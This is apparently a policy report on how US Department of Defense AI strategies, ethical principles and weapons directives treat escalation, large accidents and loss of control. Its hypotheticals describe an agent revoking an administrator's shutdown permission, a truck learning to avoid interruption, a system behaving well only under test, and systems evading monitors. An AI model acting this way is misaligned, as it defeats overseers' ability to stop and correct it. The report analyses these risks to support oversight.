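| AI Ethical Principles, 2020 | "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" | Any AI that misbehaves | Designers must provide a way to stop it |
| Data Strategy, 2020 | "potentially fatal outcomes" | People who misread data | A shared vocabulary and a data catalog |
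| Responsible AI memorandum, 2021, and Pathway, 2022 | The 2020 principles again | The same as in 2020 | Monitoring and a framework for tests |
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "catastrophic effects" | Nuclear war | A human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions |
| Weapons directive, 2023 version | "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" | Intruders | Cybersecurity, tests, and controls for switching functions off |
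| AI Adoption Strategy, 2023 | "nonlinear evolution of these technologies" | Difficulty in planning budgets | Flexible funding and frequent release |

In the 2018 summary, the Department of Defense promised safety for both the near and the long term, but none of the measures it listed is specific to the long term. It planned to write principles, fund research into reliable and explainable AI, talk to other countries, and use AI to protect civilians. Some of the research might still be useful in twenty years, but the department did not say which future systems it had in mind or how their dangers might differ from those of image recognition. The summary assigns "longer-term technology creation" to the laboratories and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), while the JAIC concentrates on "near-term execution and AI adoption". The closest the summary comes to discussing more general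 AI is its mention of a DARPA research campaign to turn computers "from specialized tools to partners in problem-solving", which it presents only as an opportunity.

The aim of reducing "misperception, miscalculation, or accidents" is more concrete, because these are familiar ways for a crisis to become a war. But the summary doesn't mention escalation or nuclear weapons, and the only remedies it links to this aim are open dialogue and joint research with other countries.

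A search of the 2018 summary, the 2023 strategy and the 2023 directive found no mention of general or superhuman AI, systems with the wrong goals, deception by a system, or resistance to shutdown. Some similar wording appears with other meanings. In 2018, the Department of Defense wanted companies to "align their AI leadership with critical defense challenges", and in 2023 it wrote about "aligning technical interfaces", but neither phrase concerns an AI system's goals. The directive's glossary includes spoofing and decoys, which an enemy uses to deceive the machine. The Defense Innovation Board used the phrase "deceptive capabilities" in a passage about animals.

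### The nuclear commitment

The Department of Defense's clearest language about catastrophe concerns nuclear war. Its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) cites the possible "catastrophic effects" of nuclear war, at home and abroad, as a reason to make it less likely. The review also warns that advances in non-nuclear capabilities will probably create "complex and unpredictable pathways for conflict escalation", and gives cyberspace, space, the air and the undersea domain as examples. It does not list AI, although AI can be part of a capability in any of those domains.

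The review also contains the firmest commitment of the period, that the United States will in all cases keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the commitment also covers assessments made before a launch order, such as whether an attack is under way.

A person in the loop can still be misled. Suppose software mistakes a glare for missiles and an officer has five minutes to confirm the warning. If every screen she can consult draws on the same sensors, she may confirm the error. The commitment also covers only nuclear weapons. In Arnold and Toner's story of the glare over the Bering Strait, the crisis begins when an American system fires conventional interceptors on its own, which the commitment would not have covered.

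### Three different dangers

People often discuss accidental escalation, large accidents and loss of control together, but the three have different causes and need different remedies.

Accidental escalation can happen even when every machine works as designed. For example, American and Chinese patrol drones might meet near a disputed reef. The American drone is programmed to turn on its targeting radar if another aircraft comes within five kilometers, and the Chinese drone is programmed to jam any radar that targets it. The American drone then treats the jamming as hostile and calls for support. Each drone follows its own side's rules, but neither side planned the whole sequence. Either government could switch off its drone, but each may be unwilling to do so first.

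A fault in an AI system can cause a large accident even if the system does not resist human control. For example, a bad update might make 200 air-defense batteries misidentify airliners on the same morning. The damage would stop once crews switched the batteries off.

Loss of control occurs when a system's own behavior keeps people from correcting it. Suppose a software agent is assigned to keep a military network running. It finds that an administrator's shutdown command interrupts the network, so it removes her permission to give the command. To do this, the agent needs a goal, enough access to change permissions, and enough ability to see that the command gets in the way, but it doesn't need malice or a wish to survive.

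A hotline between governments might stop the two drones from starting a war, but it would not fix the air-defense update. Tests before release might catch the bad update, but they would be less useful for two drones that first meet in a crisis. They would also reveal less about the network agent if it could recognize a test and behave well until it ended. Most of the Pentagon's safeguards from these years suit large accidents, the most familiar of the three dangers, since faulty equipment had killed people long before anyone used machine learning.

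### What the weapons directive meant by "loss of control"

The phrase "loss of control of the system" appears eleven times in the main text and enclosures of the Department of Defense's 2012 directive. Three of those times it is followed by "to unauthorized parties", such as hackers or enemy soldiers who capture a weapon. The other eight times it stands alone, and a reader could take it to include a weapon that its own crew can no longer control.

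The narrower reading is more likely. The enclosure on testing cites the policy paragraph containing the full phrase where it uses the short one, so the drafters were probably abbreviating. Several of the remedies, such as anti-tamper mechanisms and information security, are also defenses against people.

The 2012 text addressed one other way of losing control, the loss of a radio link. It required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle not start choosing its own targets if communications failed.

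The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), replaces the words "loss of control" with a reference to interference by unauthorized parties. The new wording is clearer and probably matches what the drafters originally meant, but it removes the phrase that could most easily have covered a machine that fails to follow its operators' instructions.

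The new definition of failure doesn't fully replace it. The glossary's definition is broad, covering any inability "to perform as intended or designed", but the rule about minimizing failures concerns only unintended engagements. A drone that ignored an order to return and circled until its fuel ran out, without attacking anything, would have failed, but that rule would not clearly apply. Other provisions might, such as the one requiring clear procedures to deactivate functions.

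Some other changes in 2023 strengthened control. In 2012, testers had to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior" that resulted from complex surroundings. The 2023 text dropped that condition, so testers must now look for such behavior whatever its cause. The Department also added limits on where a weapon may operate, alongside the existing limits on time. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) says this means the Department can't field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". Such limits would reduce the harm from a weapon that stopped obeying, as long as the limits still worked.

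Another change weakened control. The old exemption from senior review for supervised defensive weapons applied only if the weapon was in the same place as people. As Scharre explains, this let them shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The new exemptions also cover weapons that people supervise remotely over a network. This makes sense for defending an uncrewed ship, but the stop command may have to pass through software, which can fail along with the weapon.

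### How "governable" lost the word "escalatory"

Of the Department of Defense's five ethical principles for AI, the last, "governable", is the closest to loss of control. The Defense Innovation Board proposed in 2019 that AI systems should allow for "human or automated" disengagement or deactivation if they "demonstrate unintended escalatory or other behavior". In February 2020, the Department adopted wording that omitted "human or automated" and "escalatory" and called for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

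The wording of the adopted principle covers at least as much, because unintended escalation is one kind of unintended behavior. The Department also replaced the Board's "harm or disruption" with the wider "consequences". But the adopted wording gives less guidance. A test team that reads "escalatory" has a reason to ask how a drone would respond to another country's drone. It might not think of that question if the principle mentions only unintended behavior.

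Neither version handles the case of the two drones at the reef well. Both drones do what their designers intended, and their interaction causes the escalation. A supervisor who watched only the American drone might see no misbehavior that called for a shutdown. The Board did better in its commentary, where it told the Department to consider how its systems might interact with an adversary's and to watch for "escalatory dynamics". It also recommended research into escalation, strategic stability, and mutually beneficial commitments between nations.

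The phrase "human or automated" matters because an automated mechanism can act when events move too fast for people. The Board accepted that people can't always be in the loop, because of the cost and the pace and number of interactions. It was also concerned about a military equivalent of the "flash crashes" that automated trading has caused. Stock markets guard against these with rules that automatically halt trading when prices fall too far. A military version might make both drones withdraw after three exchanges, before either crew had understood what was happening. The 2020 text allows such a mechanism but drops the wording that suggested it.

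In a footnote to the principle, the Board also discussed AI that would not obey. It asked whether the Department should design AI that people can disable completely. It noted that the armed forces already use some systems that nobody can turn off or recall after a certain point, so a stricter standard for AI "could constrain the Department". It also wrote that concerns about AI "learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable", and said this was why it had framed the principle as it did.

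The comparison with existing weapons is fair for some uses of AI. A crew may be unable to recall a missile, but its flight time and the damage it can do are limited, and the crew accepts that risk when it fires. A program that keeps learning, or that can copy itself to other computers, has no such natural limit. The Board's argument is therefore more convincing for a munition that uses AI to find its target than for an agent that runs a network. The Department could have required a complete off switch for the agent without restricting the missile.

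### When an off switch works

Requiring an off switch protects well against large accidents, because a faulty air-defense battery, for example, does not stop its crew from switching it off. The requirement protects against loss of control only if the system can't work around the switch, and a system may learn to work around it without anyone noticing.

Suppose an uncrewed supply truck learns its routes by trial and error. Each delivery by the main road scores 10 points, and each delivery through a valley without radio reception scores 7, because the valley is slower. On the main road, operators halt half the runs to protect pedestrians, and a halted run scores 0. The average scores are

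main road: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5;

valley: 7.

The truck learns to use the valley, where nobody can stop it, without any representation of what an operator is. The stop button will work every time an inspector presses it on a test track, so the truck will pass a simple test of the "governable" principle.

On this problem, the Board cited work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on "safe interruptibility", which means training a system so that interruptions don't teach it to avoid being interrupted. For the truck, a simple remedy is to leave halted runs out of the score. The main road then averages 10 points and the valley 7, so the truck goes back to the road, where operators can reach it. The Board warned that interrupting a system that keeps learning, without spoiling what it learns, is "no easy task".

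That remedy corrects what a system learns from being stopped, but a more capable system might not need that experience. If it can plan ahead and has information about how people supervise it, it can work out that a stopped truck delivers nothing and choose the valley on its first day.

Adding more supervision also helps less than it seems to. Suppose three monitors each notice 70 percent of ordinary faults in time for someone to press the switch, and that each makes its mistakes independently of the others. The chance that all three miss a fault is

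0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027,

so together they catch about 97 percent. Now suppose the system's training has rewarded it for avoiding the monitors, and that whatever hides it from one hides it from all. Three monitors then catch no more than one would, which is 70 percent at best. They might catch much less, because the system would tend to misbehave where the monitors are weakest.

An off switch for such a system needs at least three things. The system must be unable to change the switch, which is easier if the switch is separate hardware. Someone must notice in time that there is a reason to use it. The system's training must also give it no reason to avoid being stopped. The 2020 principle requires the ability to detect unintended consequences and to deactivate a system. A strict tester could take this to mean that these abilities must work even when the system acts against them, but the text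 doesn't require such a test.

### What the authors could have read

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, warned about loss of control in mid-2018, around the time Shanahan approved the first AI Strategy. His paper *Technology Roulette*, published with the Center for a New American Security, has a subtitle that refers to "managing loss of control as many militaries pursue technological superiority". Danzig argued that superiority is different from security. Militaries were adopting new, complex technologies that were hard to understand and interacted with one another. He expected accidents, surprising effects and sabotage, and concluded that the American national security establishment would sometimes lose control of what it created. He argued that deterrence would not help, because it discourages deliberate attacks but doesn't prevent mistakes. He also doubted that human supervision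 would be a sufficient safeguard.

Danzig's idea of losing control was broader than the one used in this report. It included escaped pathogens and computer viruses as well as AI, and it didn't require a machine that evades its operators. His argument applies most directly to large accidents and accidental escalation. Since another country's accident could also harm Americans, he wanted the United States to plan for such accidents with its opponents as well as its allies. The 2018 summary's promise of dialogue between militaries is consistent with this, but the summary mainly argues that the United States must keep its lead.

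Arnold and Toner's *AI Accidents*, published in July 2021 between Hicks's Responsible AI memorandum and the Pathway, recommended sharing information about AI accidents, investing in safety research, building up standards and testing capacity, and working with other countries to reduce the risks. A defense department could have turned these recommendations into tasks. The 2023 strategy promises to share "best practices and lessons" between components but does not mention accidents.

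The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence went further than the Pentagon's own texts. It wrote in its March 2021 report that more general AI capabilities could bring sudden leaps and new risks. It wanted the government to watch for such advances and to invest in keeping AI systems aligned with the country's goals and values. This passage was short, and most of the very long report argued for faster adoption. The Commission also urged the United States to affirm publicly that only people can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The Department made a related promise in the following year's nuclear review, publicly setting a firm limit on AI, though the Commission may not have been the reason.

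In 2019, the Board also cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and an explanation of specification, robustness and assurance by the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It listed "mis-specifying a goal or value-function" among the faults that testers should look for, and "the ability of the system to modify itself" among the possible sources of failure. It proposed a university research program and an annual conference on AI safety, security and robustness. People advising the Secretary therefore knew that AI systems could have the wrong goals at least four years before the second AI strategy.

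On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The Department cleared its new AI strategy for publication four weeks later, on 27 June. Most of the text was probably finished by the time the statement appeared, so it would be unfair to treat the omission as a considered reply. The statement also contained no proposal for officials to adopt. However, the Department didn't release the strategy until 2 November, which left time to add a paragraph on the subject.

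### Possible reasons for the silence

The simplest explanation, that the Pentagon's AI was too limited to evade anyone's control, is convincing for 2018 but weaker for mid-2023. A program that detects trucks in drone video cannot plan or change its own permissions, and in 2018 officials had more urgent problems with it. By mid-2023, commercial language models could already write code and carry out simple plans, and Hicks set up a task force on them that August. A strategy for adopting future technology should also look beyond the systems already in use, and the Department had said in 2018 that it would think about the long term.

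Officials may also have left these dangers to other policies and programs. The evidence for this is good for nuclear weapons, which had their own review and, as the Board noted, additional programs for authorization, safety and reliability. Autonomous weapons had a directive, and Horowitz told DefenseScoop that other policies covered cyber systems. But this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the directive doesn't discuss loss of control and the nuclear commitment addresses it only for decisions about using nuclear weapons.

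Other agencies took up the subject late in the period. On 30 October 2023, three days before the Defense Department released its strategy, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It listed among its concerns that the most capable models might evade human control through deception, and it gave the Commerce Department much of the work on reporting and standards. Pentagon officials could reasonably have left such models to Commerce from then on, but that can't explain the text of the strategy, which they had cleared in June.

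Officials may have doubted the risk, as many AI researchers did, but the public texts contain no argument against it, so there is little evidence for or against this explanation. The closest thing to a judgment is the Board's footnote, which called the concern "not unreasonable". Elsewhere, the Board warned against "anthropomorphizing" machines and expecting them to think like people. Taking that advice too far could lead a reader to dismiss all talk of disobedient AI as science fiction, even though the supply truck in the valley is out of reach without deliberately disobeying anyone.

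The last explanation, that the strategies existed to promote adoption, fits the 2023 text best. That text is titled an adoption strategy, and its page on risk deals mostly with budgets, theft, privacy and bias. Officials trying to persuade reluctant components to use AI have little reason to describe how it could escape their control. The explanation fits the 2018 summary less well, because that document has a whole section on ethics and safety.

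A related explanation is that the Board weighed a stricter off-switch standard against military freedom of action. Its remark that such a standard "could constrain the Department" supports this. The Board disclosed this reasoning in a footnote to a supporting document, but the Department's announcement of the principles mentions neither the stricter standard nor the reason for avoiding it.

The 2018 strategy probably omits catastrophic and loss-of-control risks mainly because the technology was limited, and the 2023 strategy mainly because it aimed to promote adoption. Neither explanation assumes that anyone hid a known danger. But the Department promised attention to long-term safety in 2018, and it replaced that strategy in 2023 without mentioning what had happened to the promise.

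### What came later

In October 2024, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI that dealt directly with some of these dangers. It made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for companies that volunteered to have their models tested before release. The tests were to include checking whether a model could carry out malicious behavior on its own. A framework issued with the memorandum also prohibited national security agencies from removing the human in the loop for nuclear decisions, which turned the promise in the 2022 review into a rule about AI. This divided the work between civilians, who would test the most capable models, and the Pentagon, which would use them. The arrangement depended on the test results reaching the officers who would rely on those models.

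Congress then required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, under the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The committee must examine AI more advanced than any existing system, including artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It must propose policies for evaluating and adopting such systems and for reducing their risks, and its report is due by 31 January 2027. Because its work includes adoption, its members will face the same pressures as the JAIC and the CDAO did, but they can't leave out the subject, as the two strategies did.

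In June 2026, President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 called for AI that is "steerable, and controllable". In ordinary use, these words mean that people can correct or redirect a system while it is running, as well as stop it. A steerable supply truck, for example, would go back to the main road when its operators told it to. This language addresses loss of control more directly than anything in the Department's own strategies or principles from 2018 to 2023. Its effect will depend on whether officials turn it into a test that a system can fail. They have also received orders to remove barriers to rapid deployment, and Hegseth had already told them to accept the risks of "imperfect alignment".

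The need for such a test became clearer in 2026, when AI laboratories' own agents acted outside their authorization. These incidents did not involve military systems, but the Pentagon now relies on commercial models for office work and targeting, so the omission is much harder to defend than it was in 2018.
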